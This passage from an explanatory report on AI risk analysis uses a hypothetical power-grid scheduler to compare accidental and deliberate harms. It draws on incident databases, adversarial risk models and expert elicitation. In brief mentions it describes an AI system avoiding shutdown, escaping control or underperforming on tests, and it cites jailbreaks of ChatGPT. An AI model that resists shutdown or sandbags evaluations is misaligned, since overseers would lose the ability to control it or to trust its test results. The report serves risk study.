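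An estimate of how likely an attack is can change that likelihood if the attacker learns of it. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives the example of experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who knows the ranking might avoid the top two, because the defenders may be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too unlikely to work. The attacker would then choose the third, making the ranking wrong. A less confident attacker might instead take the experts' advice on which attack is most likely to succeed, in which case a random ranking would have been just as accurate.

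Secrecy does not solve the problem, because the attacker may still find out something the defender does not know. In Brown and Cox's main example, plan A succeeds with probability 0.3 and plan B with probability 0.6, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender's budget can cut the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each plan to 200,000. If the attacker learns nothing more, B is the attacker's obvious choice. Defending only against B then saves 540,000 lives on average, compared with 480,000 for defending against both.

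Now suppose the attacker can find out beforehand whether B would work. Four times in ten it would not, and the attacker turns to A. Concentrating on B still saves 540,000 lives, but splitting the budget now saves 576,000. The defender's estimates of success were correct, but they led to the wrong defence because they left out what the attacker could learn.

By Brown and Cox's own figures, an attacker who can research both plans strikes 72% of the time and always succeeds, while one who can research neither always strikes and succeeds 60% of the time. The defender therefore seems to be at greater risk from the better-informed attacker. Brown and Cox also say that the defender's risk is lowest against that attacker, since some attacks then no longer look worthwhile, but the information only helps the attacker avoid failures and does not prevent any successful attacks.

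Their other main example shows that plentiful data may not help either. The records are hypothetical:

| Attackers | Successes with A | Successes with B |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both kinds of attacker succeed almost twice as often with B as with A. A looks more dangerous in the totals only because the elite attackers mostly used it, so a defender who has only the totals would protect against A. If better defences against A lead attackers to switch to B, each group's success rate will roughly double. However, the elite attackers must have had some reason for using the better plan so rarely, perhaps its cost, and that reason might stop many of them from switching.

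Brown and Cox recommend the defence that does best in the worst case, whatever the attacker might know. In the example with two plans, splitting the budget keeps expected deaths to 144,000 at most, whereas concentrating on B could lead to 342,000. They would also spend less effort guessing where attackers will strike and more helping infrastructure survive and recover wherever an attack occurs.

### Replies from the defenders of probability and game theory

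Brown and Cox were responding to a 2010 article by Barry Ezell and four colleagues. Ezell's group held that all probabilities depend on the assessor's knowledge, whether they concern terrorists or storms, and that expected loss is a useful first indicator of terrorism risk. Ezell and Collins replied to the criticism in a letter, saying that intelligence analysts already consider what terrorists know and that toy examples do not prove the proposed alternatives would work on a realistic scale.

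Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, replied that analysts cannot take account of things they don't know, and that one counterexample refutes a general claim. Ezell and Collins had pointed to the high standards of a US military system for predicting political crises, which aimed for 80% accuracy. Brown and Cox quoted an evaluation which found that crude models could nearly reach this target largely by assuming that whatever was happening would continue, though such models miss the start of every new conflict.

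Brown and Cox are right that using the formula can lead to the wrong choice of defence, as their examples show. This is a serious fault in something meant to guide spending. But the examples do not show how often this happens with real ports and power stations, so Ezell and Collins can reasonably ask for more than toy cases. Brown and Cox accept that the usefulness of probabilistic assessment "depends on how it is done".

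Much of the disagreement concerns one term. If d is the defence and a is the attack, the expected loss is

L(d) = Σₐ P(a | d) × P(success | a, d) × harm(a, d)

Treating attackers like the weather means assuming they would do the same thing whatever the defence, so that P(a | d), the probability of attack a given defence d, is replaced with P(a). *Computational Efficiency in Multivariate Adversarial Risk Analysis Models* (2021) warns that this fails when an intelligent adversary can watch what the defender does. A simple game-theoretic model instead works out the attacker's best reply to each defence and gives that attack a probability of 1. Cox recommended models of this kind in 2008, with the defender choosing a defence based on the predicted reply.

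In *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, Rios and Rios Insua point out that most versions of game theory unrealistically assume each side knows the other's aims and beliefs, although terrorists and governments both try to hide theirs. They propose an alternative called adversarial risk analysis, in which the defender models the attacker's decision using probability distributions for whatever is unknown about the attacker's aims and beliefs. Solving the attacker's problem repeatedly with values drawn from these distributions gives a probability for each attack.

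A crude version for the grid might put a 70% chance on the ministry noticing the new console and switching paths, and a 30% chance on it keeping its old habits. Its chance of success would then be

0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.018 ≈ 0.04

The 70% is still a guess, but critics can dispute it directly, whereas the original estimate's reliance on habits depended on an unstated assumption that the ministry would never notice.

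The attacker may also be modelling the defender, who then has to model the attacker's model, and so on without end. Rios and Rios Insua stop when the defender runs out of information, then use a distribution that favours no particular answer and check how much the advice depends on it. Their example is a decision about putting undercover marshals on American flights. The government thinks one type of hijacker would try to predict its decision, and it has some idea of how. It has no such information about a second type, so it directly estimates how likely those hijackers think it is that marshals will be on board.

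A big advantage of testing a principle against the worst case is that the regulator can calculate the 0.05 without knowing the ministry's habits or what it has noticed, though the regulator still needs good estimates for each path. If people must always be able to shut the scheduler down, the regulator has to consider the easiest way to prevent a shutdown, because an adversary may look for it. Faulty updates and storms happen regardless of which way is easiest, so ordinary probabilities suit them well. Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they surveyed, including nuclear power and aviation, similarly combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probabilities for the wider range of risks.

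### When accidents and attacks combine

*AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) assigns unintended failures to safety and deliberate attacks to security, each with its own methods. Many cases need both sets of methods. Anderson and Needham reported that in surveys of banking systems and utility meters, the great majority of security failures came from people exploiting blunders in design and management. One large British bank stored each customer's encrypted PIN on the card so that cash machines could check it while the main computer was busy. Nothing tied the PIN to the account number, and a thief found that he could change the account number on his own card to someone else's and withdraw their money with his own PIN.

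An accident could open the way for an attack on the grid too. After a storm, an engineer opens a remote connection so that the supplier can repair the scheduler overnight, and then forgets to close it. This happens often enough that there is a 5% chance in any week that a connection is open. Intruders who find one can take over the scheduler with probability 0.6, but otherwise their chance is only 0.01. If the attack comes in a random week, the chance of a takeover is

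0.05 × 0.6 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.04

A criminal gang has no need to choose a week at random. If it checks every week for a year, and the weeks are independent, it has a 93% chance of finding an open connection:

1 − 0.95⁵² ≈ 0.93

Its chance of taking over the scheduler is then about 0.93 × 0.6, or 0.56. A safety analyst might have ignored the connection because it harms nobody by itself. A security analyst might have listed "no open connections" among the domain facts because company rules forbid them, and so missed this one.

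The gang takes over the scheduler in January and demands a ransom. The regulator wants to shut the scheduler down, but only two engineers can balance the grid by hand. Nobody at the company intended this shortage, and the gang may not know about it, but it makes the threat far more serious.

An attack can also set off an accident. Dishonest electricity traders might falsify weather data to move prices, causing the scheduler to underestimate demand and overloaded lines to fail one after another. The traders wanted a profit and may lose money in the blackout. An analyst would need a model of the traders' choices to predict the false data, and an ordinary engineering model to predict how the failures spread. Brown and Cox make a related point that the importance of an attack on substations depends on whether it could lead to a blackout like the accidental one in the north-eastern United States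 in 2003.

*SoK* (2026), a survey of AI and the security of critical infrastructure, distinguishes three kinds of attacker: those who use AI to strengthen an attack, those who compromise an AI system in use, and those who tamper, before deployment, with something the system depends on. The gang compromises the scheduler in use, while the ministry had its contractor sabotage the shutdown arrangements before deployment. An accident can make either attack easier. *An Adversarial Risk Analysis Framework for Cybersecurity* (2019) shows how to include accidents and attacks in one model, treating a physical threat as a chance event and a cyberattack as the attacker's decision. For the grid, the forgotten connection would be a chance event, and the gang would decide whether to attack after seeing it.

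Some governments prefer an "all-hazards" approach, seeking protections that work in every kind of emergency. Zhuang and Bier (2007) objected that this approach does not explicitly account for how terrorists will respond. Training 20 more engineers to run the grid by hand would help whether a faulty update or a gang had disabled the scheduler. But a gang, unlike a faulty update, might hear about the training and attack the control desks as well.

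## Which route causes more harm, according to the records?

The AI Incident Database, a non-profit project, has collected news reports of harms and near misses involving AI since November 2020, and held more than 1,200 incidents by late 2025. Accidents outnumber deliberate harms in the most careful count of these incidents, but the two are about equal in a newer automated count.

### Six mechanisms of harm

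In *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, a study for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Hoffmann (2025) used more than 200 incidents that CSET had already examined in depth. CSET had traced each incident's "chain of harm", the events that led from the use of an AI system to the damage. Hoffmann found six recurring patterns in these chains.

| Mechanism | How the harm comes about | A recorded incident |
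|---|---|---|
| Harm by design (intentional) | The developer builds a system to do harm | Apps produce fake nude images of real women and girls |
| Misuse (intentional) | A user does harm with a system, against its developer's intentions | Antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller", and Google's image search ranked them top for that phrase |
| Attack on an AI system (intentional) | An attacker makes the system misbehave | Users wrote prompts that got ChatGPT past its safeguards and into giving instructions for crimes |
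| AI failure (unintentional) | The system makes errors, breaks down or gives biased results | An algorithm in Arkansas mishandled conditions such as cerebral palsy and miscalculated home-care hours for over 19% of the people in the programme |
| Failure of human oversight (unintentional) | People who should catch the system's errors miss them | The British government cancelled thousands of visas because of faulty voice recognition |
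| Integration harm (unintentional) | A working system does damage in the setting where people put it | A gunfire detector in Chicago sent police out about 70 times a day, and they became slower to answer emergency calls |

The visa case is the most directly relevant to human control. Immigrants to Britain had to pass an English test, and the company that ran it used software to catch people who sat the test for others. Over three years the software flagged 97% of the recordings as suspicious. Two members of staff had to agree before a result became invalid, so people made the final decision on every test. They still declared more than half of the flagged tests invalid. Hoffmann attributes this mainly to automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and to anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Nobody seems to have looked at the results as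 a whole, where the 97% rate would have been easy to notice.

Human control can also fail when people have too little time to act. American road-safety investigators found many crashes in which a car's autopilot handed control back to the driver less than one second before impact. Those drivers had even less real control than the officer who had eight seconds to review a missile strike.

### Doubtful cases

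CSET had not picked its original incidents at random, so Hoffmann checked the six mechanisms against a random sample of 200 from the database. AI failures contributed to 89 of these, far more than any other mechanism. An incident can have more than one mechanism, so the counts do not add up to 200. Hoffmann reports that most incidents came from unintentional mechanisms, but at least 24% of the sample involved intentional harm. In 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused an ordinary system or used one built to do harm. Both count as intentional, so this doesn't affect the comparison between deliberate and accidental harm.

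Uncertainty about intent does affect the comparison. Hoffmann accepts that intent is a spectrum, and that many incidents come from negligence or even "reckless disregard of easily foreseeable harm". Outsiders rarely know enough about a company's internal decisions to classify these incidents properly, so Hoffmann treats borderline cases as unintentional unless there is evidence to the contrary.

Starbucks, for example, used software that scheduled staff based on predicted customer numbers. Workers got their shifts at short notice, and their weekly hours varied greatly. Hoffmann classes this as integration harm because the company probably did not mean to cause hardship. Under the Model Penal Code, a manager who was practically certain that staff would suffer would have acted knowingly, but the case would still count as unintentional unless a leaked memo revealed this.

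The rule can only err by counting deliberate harms as accidental. Suppose that 110 of the 200 incidents were counted as purely unintentional, but that the company had secretly wanted the harm in 15 of them. The true figure would be 95, and accidents would no longer be a majority. (The 110 and 15 are invented.) The rule is still sensible, since the alternative is to accuse companies of deliberate harm without evidence. It also mostly concerns the border between harm by design and integration harm, so it probably has little effect on the 89 AI failures, where intent is unlikely, as when an algorithm mishandles cerebral palsy.

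### What the literature warns about

The MIT AI Risk Repository also codes intent, but its entries are warnings, many about things that have never happened. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,725 risks from 74 documents that classify the dangers of AI, and codes how each document presents the cause. It labels 35% of the risks intentional and 35% unintentional. The other 30% could be either or had no clearly stated intent.

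This even split does not measure how often each kind of harm occurs. If 20 documents list deepfake fraud, the repository can contain 20 entries for it, regardless of how many people have lost money to it. Slattery and colleagues state that they did not capture likelihood or severity.

The repository also defines intent more broadly than Hoffmann, who counts a harm as intentional only when a developer, user or attacker means to cause it. In the repository, a risk is intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even if the goal belongs to an AI system. Among risks from AI systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones, 52% are labelled "intentional" and 14% "unintentional". Mythos 5's attack on the open-source project could therefore count as intentional in the repository but unintentional in Hoffmann's scheme.

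The repository is more useful for finding out where writers disagree:

| Risk | Intentional | Unintentional | Either or unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 82% | 1% | 17% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 2% | 78% | 20% |
| Concentration of power and unfair sharing of benefits | 35% | 33% | 31% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 13% | 39% | 48% |

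Fraud is deliberate by definition, so the top row is unsurprising. The literature is split almost evenly between deliberate and accidental concentration of power. Someone may use AI to seize power, like the coup plotters that Davidson and colleagues describe, or power may collect in a few hands because advanced AI requires so much money and computing equipment. The last row is the closest to the principle of human control. Most writers who give a cause think that people will lose control without anyone intending it, but almost half of the entries leave the intent open. A scenario for concentration of power or loss of control that considers only one route leaves out a possibility that many writers take seriously.

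### Newer counts by machine

Researchers at MIT have also used language models to classify real incidents by the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository. One set of results, published on the AI Incident Database's website, has 560 unintentional incidents (57%), 416 intentional ones (42%) and 12 others. In an incident tracker from the repository, which covers the full dataset, about half of the incidents are classified as intentional.

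The two figures are compatible. The website's results cover 988 incidents, but the database's numbering had reached 1,470 by the end of April 2026, so the results probably leave out many newer cases. According to the tracker's timeline, also from the MIT AI Risk Repository, the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025, while the share from AI systems that lacked capability or robustness fell over the same period.

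Much of the growth comes from scams and fake video. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Booth (2026) reported for TIME that incidents with malicious actors have risen eightfold since 2022. Self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems that appeared most often in the records before 2023, but deepfake video has since outnumbered all three combined.

The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small trial in which two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same ten incidents. On questions of cause, which include intent, every model agreed with the reviewers' final answers more often than the reviewers had at first agreed with each other. Ten incidents is a very small sample, but the result is encouraging for using language models to judge intent from news stories.

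The reviewers agreed much less about how serious each harm was, scoring 0.31 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A route with fewer incidents could still cause more harm, so comparing the routes requires adding up the harm, which nobody can do if trained reviewers disagree this much about its size.

The label "intentional" has a problem of its own. Among the 988 incidents on the website, the classifier named an AI system as the cause in 699, a human in 281 and something else in eight. Even if every incident in the last two groups was intentional, the number of intentional incidents that it blamed on an AI system would be at least

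416 − (281 + 8) = 127

In some of these incidents, the classifier may have labeled the video generator as the cause when it should have labeled the fraudster. Others may involve a system that pursued a goal nobody wanted it to have. The 42% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of incidents in which a person meant harm.

The OECD runs a much larger monitor, with about 18,900 incidents and hazards reported in the news. Its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) groups them into 14 themes, such as synthetic media, cyberattacks and child safety. Themes like these are a poor guide to intent, because child safety could include both a blackmailer's fake photographs and a chatbot's bad advice to a teenager.

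### What the records leave out

All of these incident counts depend on what journalists cover. Hoffmann warns that the database contains too many attention-grabbing cases, and suspects that it understates integration harm relative to misuse. A badly designed shift schedule is less newsworthy than a cloned celebrity voice, and people tend to rate a harm as larger when they think someone intended it. Daniel Atherton, an editor at the database, told Booth that news reports capture only "a fraction of the lived realities" of people whom AI has harmed. He also thinks that greater media scrutiny explains part of the rise in recorded incidents.

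The editors' searches also affect the totals. The AI Incident Database (2026) added 109 incidents between February and April 2026, after concentrated searches of Balkan and other south-eastern European news for cases it had missed. The database's next roundup (2026) contained a large cluster from Kosovo and included a warning that such clusters do not measure how often harm occurs. That search began with reports of AI-generated and manipulated media around an election, so it probably added mostly deliberate harms, whereas a search that began with hospital software would have found more accidents.

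Press coverage therefore probably exaggerates the deliberate share, while Hoffmann's rule for doubtful cases reduces it. Nobody knows the size of either effect, so they may not cancel out.

Some harms never become incidents. Hoffmann mentions companion chatbots that damage human relationships and students who rely too much on AI. These harms rarely produce an event that a reporter could date. In the grid scenario, the company's engineers lost their skills over nine years in which nothing newsworthy happened. The ministry's useless console would also have been missing from the database for three years, because nobody knew about it. When the lines failed, reporters would have written about the faulty update, and a coder would have recorded an AI failure. The loss of manual skills would have appeared only if someone had asked why the regulator withdrew the shutdown order.

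The records are least informative about rare catastrophes. For example, if accidents caused 60 losses a year and deliberate acts caused 40, at $1 million each, accidents would do more harm, at $60 million a year compared with $40 million. But if there were also a one-in-1,000 chance each year of sabotage that costs $100 billion, the expected loss from deliberate acts would rise to $140 million a year. Ten years of records would still have a 99% chance of containing no such sabotage.

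A clean record is also weaker evidence than it seems. If no AI system has caused a national blackout in six years, the highest yearly probability p that still leaves a 5% chance of such a run is given by

(1 − p)⁶ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.39

Six years without an event can therefore only rule out a yearly risk above 39%, at 95% confidence. This assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, which seems unlikely for AI.

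The same caution applies to Hoffmann's finding that harm so far correlates only weakly with how capable a system is. Many of the recorded systems were simple, single-purpose tools, and Hoffmann reasonably objects to policies that look only at the most powerful models. But a catastrophe that requires a very capable system could not have appeared in the records before such systems existed.

### The regulator's choice

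If the grid's regulator were choosing between a switch that the ministry cannot disable and a weekend of manual operation every winter, these records would offer fairly good support for manual operation. Human oversight has repeatedly failed around quite ordinary software, including in places where the rules gave people the final say. The records don't show how likely this is on a power grid, but they show that the company's kind of failure is common enough to plan for.

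The records are almost no help on the switch. The deliberate harms in them are mostly scams and fake images, and we can learn very little from a rise in those about whether a ministry would sabotage a regulator's controls. None of the incidents Hoffmann describes involves anyone secretly taking away other people's power to stop a system. That is only weak evidence that it does not happen, because officials who could do this could probably also keep it out of the news.

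Hoffmann recommends making incident reports mandatory, with details of the AI system involved. The EU's AI Act and California's Senate Bill 53 already require developers to report some incidents, but Booth notes that these laws cover only the most serious or safety-critical ones. Broader rules would probably improve the evidence on accidents more than the evidence on sabotage, since a grid company might report a near miss, but a ministry would be unlikely to report its own sabotage.

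## How is a scenario given a probability and a size?

The country has only ever had one national scheduler, so the grid's regulator cannot use incident records to work out how often one will cause a blackout. The regulator can instead split a scenario into steps, estimate each one and combine the estimates. Nuclear engineers have worked this way since the 1970s. SaferAI, the research organisation behind Touzet and colleagues' paper, has tried to do the same for AI, starting with cybercrime.

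### From a test score to a loss

Touzet and colleagues treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, and the reason is easiest to see from the formula that the score feeds into. For misuse, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, multiply four terms:

Expected yearly loss = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × loss per success

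The score is not one of the four and can only change someone's estimate of them, perhaps by a different amount for each. For example, a model that writes better phishing emails might triple the number of people who try fraud but make no difference against a well-defended bank.

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, give a worked example for criminals who hold small companies' data to ransom without any help from AI. They assume ten gangs, each making 200 attempts a year, of which 6.4% succeed at a cost to the victim of about $0.8 million:

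10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

About $165,000 of the cost per successful attack is ransom, assuming that 30% of victims pay an average of $550,000. The other $650,000 is the cost of recovery, so the criminals receive about a fifth of what the victims lose.

The equivalent calculation for an accident, which has no attackers to count, uses how often the triggering event happens, the chance that the remaining steps follow, and the harm if they do.

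### Carrying a range through three steps

Here is the grid company's decline as three steps in a single winter, with invented estimates:

| Step | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A faulty update makes the scheduler underestimate demand in cold weather | 10% | 20% | 40% |
| Given that, nobody corrects the schedules before the main lines overload | 20% | 40% | 80% |
| Given both, the engineers cannot take over and the lines fail | 20% | 40% | 80% |

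Each estimate assumes that the earlier steps have already happened, so the estimates can be multiplied. The middle values give 0.2 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.032, or a 3.2% chance of a blackout. The three low values give 0.4%, and the three high values give 25.6%. This range overstates the uncertainty if the three estimates are wrong for unrelated reasons, because they are then unlikely to be all too high or all too low.

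Monte Carlo simulation deals with this by having a computer pick a random value for each step, multiply the three, record the answer and repeat the process thousands of times. If it picks the middle value half the time and each extreme a quarter of the time, about 97% of the answers lie between 0.8% and 12.8%, and the average is 4.6%. The average is higher than 3.2% because a high value raises the answer by more than a low value reduces it. If a blackout costs $5 billion, the expected loss is about $228 million a winter. A full risk model would also include a range for the $5 billion, and would use smooth curves instead of three fixed values.

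So far the computer has picked each value without regard to the others. But a company that installs bad updates has probably neglected its training too. A Bayesian network can include this connection. It is a diagram in which arrows show which facts affect the probability of which others, and here it needs one extra fact, how well the company is run, with an arrow to each of the three steps. Say there is a 25% chance that the company is well run, in which case all the low values apply, a 50% chance that it is ordinary and a 25% chance that it is badly run:

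0.25 × 0.004 + 0.5 × 0.032 + 0.25 × 0.256 ≈ 0.081

The average has risen from 4.6% to 8.1%, and the expected loss has risen to about $405 million, even though the estimates for each step are the same.

An analyst can also use the network to revise the estimates. If a faulty update turns up in December, the chance that the company is badly run rises from 25% to 44%, and the chance that the other two steps will follow is 36%. An analyst who treated the steps as unrelated would put the chance of those two steps at 20%.

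Touzet and colleagues suggest using copulas when analysts suspect a connection between events but cannot identify its cause. Copulas are functions that link the probabilities of several events without specifying what causes what. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues leaves them out for simplicity. It also leaves out an obvious connection between two of its terms, which is that a higher chance of success would probably attract more attackers.

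### Asking experts

Analysts base figures like the 20% and the 40% on records where they can and otherwise ask experts, as the US nuclear regulator does for power plants. Experts have well-known weaknesses, such as overrating the kind of disaster that has recently been in the news, so there are formal procedures for asking them.

SaferAI uses a method called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") to collect expert estimates. Each expert first answers alone. The group then discusses the answers, each expert revises their own in private, and the organisers combine the results. For each quantity, experts give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their percentage confidence that the true value lies in that range.

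The same procedure turns benchmark scores into probabilities. *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), an earlier SaferAI study, pointed out that no cybersecurity benchmark linked its scores to concrete threats. The experts therefore see tasks from a benchmark in order of difficulty. For each task, they consider a model that can solve that task and all easier ones but usually fails at anything harder. They then estimate how likely a criminal gang with full access to that model is to complete a given step of the attack. Five tasks give five points on a curve, and a new model's test results determine its position on the curve.

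These estimates are hard to make. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts for their study of misuse, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 estimates for a single scenario, each with a range and a written reason, and then complete a second round. One expert, who had apparently overlooked the figure for attacks without AI, gave a figure for attacks with AI that was a third as large. Another gave the same answer for every task, however difficult.

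The nine experts covered only one of the study's nine scenarios. For the other eight, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five experts with different professional backgrounds, and one human specialist looked through the results for implausible values.

### The results for cybercrime

The nine scenarios range from an amateur's phishing emails to espionage by a leading state, and two of them involve state-backed hackers sabotaging electricity companies. The attackers follow RAND's five capability levels. Murray and colleagues divided each attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hackers' tactics, and assumed that the attacker must succeed at every step. They took their tasks from the benchmarks Cybench, which has 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which uses 40 real software flaws.

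They then compared a world without useful AI to two others. In the first, attackers have the best models of October 2025. In the second, they have a model that can solve every task in both benchmarks. October 2025 is now more than a year ago, so the second may be the better guide to what attackers can use.

In seven of the nine scenarios, the AI of October 2025 raised the expected loss. These are the simulated experts' figures for ransom attacks on small companies:

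| Attackers' AI | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Solves both benchmarks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the range for October 2025 is about 200 times the bottom. The most likely value is almost the same as the $102 million for attacks without AI, so anyone who saw only those two numbers might conclude that AI had made no difference. The study instead compares averages, which depend heavily on the upper end of the range. The human experts expected a much larger increase for the same scenario.

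In the remaining two scenarios, espionage and ransom attacks on large companies, AI appeared to lower the risk. The simulated experts wrote that AI tools could mislead skilled attackers and slow them down. They also gave narrower, more even ranges than the ones they started from, which cut off the upper end and lowered the average. At least part of the drop therefore comes from how a language model expresses uncertainty, so it would be a mistake to conclude that AI makes espionage less dangerous.

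The scenario of an attack on a large electricity company gave a more useful result because it showed which step was holding the attackers back, which a single score for hacking ability would not. The simulated experts thought that the AI of 2025 could not help much with the attack's most sophisticated step, but that a model able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could.

Some of the links between benchmarks and reality are very weak. The researchers tied the size of ransom payments to Cybench because some of its puzzles involve encryption, but they admit that payments may have little to do with either benchmark. They also assumed that attackers can get around an AI developer's restrictions and that defenders do not improve. They advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and have more confidence in comparisons between scenarios. But in the only scenario where anyone could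 check, the simulated experts' estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% below those of human experts. Comparisons between scenarios are reliable only if the error is about the same size in the other eight.

The figures for attacks without AI are better supported, because the researchers could check them against outside data. Their assumptions imply that a ten-person gang collects $2.1 million in ransom a year, or $210,000 per member before costs, which is plausible. At that rate, everyone in the business would together collect about $600 million a year, compared with the $813 million in ransom payments that Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, counted for 2024. The methodology paper by Murray and colleagues describes another check, in which the researchers secretly falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer. The reviewer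 objected to all three, which is reassuring, though only one reviewer was tested.

### Bands and a report card

In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025), Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues accepted rougher numbers to try to cover as many of the ways an AI system could harm society as possible, whereas SaferAI studied a few scenarios in depth.

The assessor starts with what the system can do, what it knows and what its surroundings allow it to do, and looks for hazards close to each. The assessor then traces risk pathways from these to harm in society, working both forwards from the system and backwards from the harm. The pathways include ways a harm can grow as it spreads, for example because it accumulates or an adversary exploits it. Some hazards come from incompetence, like the grid's faulty update, and others from competence, like a scheduler that is good at avoiding shutdown.

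The assessor assigns each pathway a likelihood band and a severity band, with six levels of severity from marginal to globally catastrophic. Each band spans roughly a factor of ten. A workbook combines the bands into a report card of risk levels, and other documents record the evidence and assumptions behind each risk level so that critics can see and challenge them.

Wisakanto and colleagues doubt that precise probabilities mean much for AI. Engineers can assess a power network by listing its generators, transformers and breakers and combining their failure rates. A neural network has no comparable parts, and it may fail in ways nobody has listed.

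Wide bands lose less than one might expect. The two estimates for the grid, 4.6% and 8.1%, would both fit in a band from 1% to 10%, and the data hardly justify a finer distinction. The formula they suggest for likelihood is more of a problem:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

The grid company scenario involves no misuse, so an assessor would have to broaden the middle term to include neglect. Separate steps, like those in the grid table, suit accidents better.

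### Fixed requirements alongside probabilities

Three of the industries that Touzet and colleagues surveyed show how probabilities work alongside fixed requirements, which a design either meets or fails:

| Industry | Fixed requirement | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power | The reactor survives a set list of accidents, such as a burst cooling pipe combined with the worst single failure of a safety system | The yearly chance of damage to the core, and of a release of radiation |
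| Aviation | The aircraft can still climb if an engine fails at the worst moment of take-off | The chance of a catastrophic failure per flight hour |
| Finance | The bank survives a severe recession that the regulator has specified | The loss that a portfolio will exceed on only one day in 20, and the average loss on such days |

American aviation rules limit catastrophic failures to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one in 114,000 years of continuous flying.

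The two approaches make up for each other's weaknesses. A fixed test gives a clear answer, but only about accidents that someone thought to list. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island combined equipment failures with human errors in a way that the fixed tests of the time covered poorly. Probabilistic methods, which engineers had first applied to a whole reactor in 1975, were better suited to that kind of accident, and their use spread afterwards.

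Touzet and colleagues argue that some harms from AI are so severe that their probability must be zero, and that developers should have to prove this. They accept that nobody can currently provide such a proof, because developers train AI models instead of designing them part by part. Zero is a stricter standard than the nuclear industry meets, since a reactor that passes every test can still fail in a way the tests don't cover.

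The principle of human control allows a more modest fixed requirement, a shutdown drill, which an inspector can run without understanding the scheduler. Probabilities are still needed for situations the drill doesn't cover, such as a shutdown during a worse storm than anyone has practised for.

### False precision

The 8.1% chance of blackout comes from nine invented numbers and a guess about management, though it looks like a measurement. The expert panels' figures are better informed, but they are still opinions about an event that has never happened. Touzet and colleagues themselves warn that people give numbers too much weight, especially numbers that look precise. Because of this worry, the US Navy keeps probabilities out of its certification of submarines' safety against flooding and accepts only evidence that somebody can verify, such as measurements and tests.

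The usual reply is that people who refuse to state a probability still act on one. If a regulator spends $10 million a year on drills to prevent a $5 billion blackout, the spending makes financial sense only if the drills cut the yearly risk by at least 0.2 percentage points. Once that figure is written down, an engineer can object that it is unrealistic. Numerical predictions can also be shown to be wrong, as Murray and colleagues point out in their methodology paper. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and the damage stays flat, someone has to find the error, whereas a prediction that the risk will rise "significantly" could fit almost any outcome.

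That is a good argument for making estimates, but not for reporting them to a decimal place. A fair summary of the grid example is "somewhere between 1% and 13%, and higher if the company is badly run", rather than 8.1% alone.

A range that honestly reflects experts' doubts about the steps in a model can still be too narrow, because it leaves out the possibility that harm will come by a path missing from the model. Bayesian networks can allow for missing causes with a leak term. SaferAI set this term to zero for simplicity, while acknowledging that its models do not contain every path. It also says that it probably underestimates rare, extreme losses and would model those separately.

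### Where the numbers are weaker

Estimates are generally less reliable for deliberate harm than for accidental harm, mainly because the number of attempts is hard to estimate. Attackers do not publish their plans or failures, and they may change their approach when defences change. The chance that an attempt succeeds is easier to estimate, because testers can attack a copy of the system. For accidental harm, every update and drill adds a little evidence.

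But rarity and secrecy make a scenario harder to estimate than intent does. Ransom attacks are deliberate, yet they are common enough for insurers, police and payment tracers to count, so the $102 million estimate rests on more evidence than any estimate of a scheduler's first blackout. A ministry secretly disabling a regulator's switch is both rare and hidden. The regulator has only one ministry to observe, which is too little to establish a frequency, however many experts it consults.

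Estimates for scenarios in which an AI system itself escapes control are also weaker because, unlike estimates for ransom attacks, they can't start from a rate that predates AI. If the system performs worse in tests than it could, every estimate based on its test results will be too low.

The two routes therefore justify different amounts of detail. In 1996 the risk analyst Elisabeth Paté-Cornell described six levels of analysis, which Touzet and colleagues recommend for AI. They range from naming a hazard, through describing the worst case and giving a single best estimate, to drawing a set of curves that show the risk and how far experts disagree about it. A few winters of drills could provide enough data to draw a curve for the company's decline. For the ministry's scheme, the regulator would do better to stop at the worst case, assume someone will try it, and estimate only how far they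 would get.

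## How do scenarios decide what an AI system is tested for?

The grid's regulator cannot test a scheduler for everything, and would learn little from most tests about whether people can still shut the scheduler down. A scenario narrows the choice of tests. The analyst finds the hardest step in the scenario, identifies the ability or tendency that step requires, designs a test for it, and decides in advance which result would be unacceptable.

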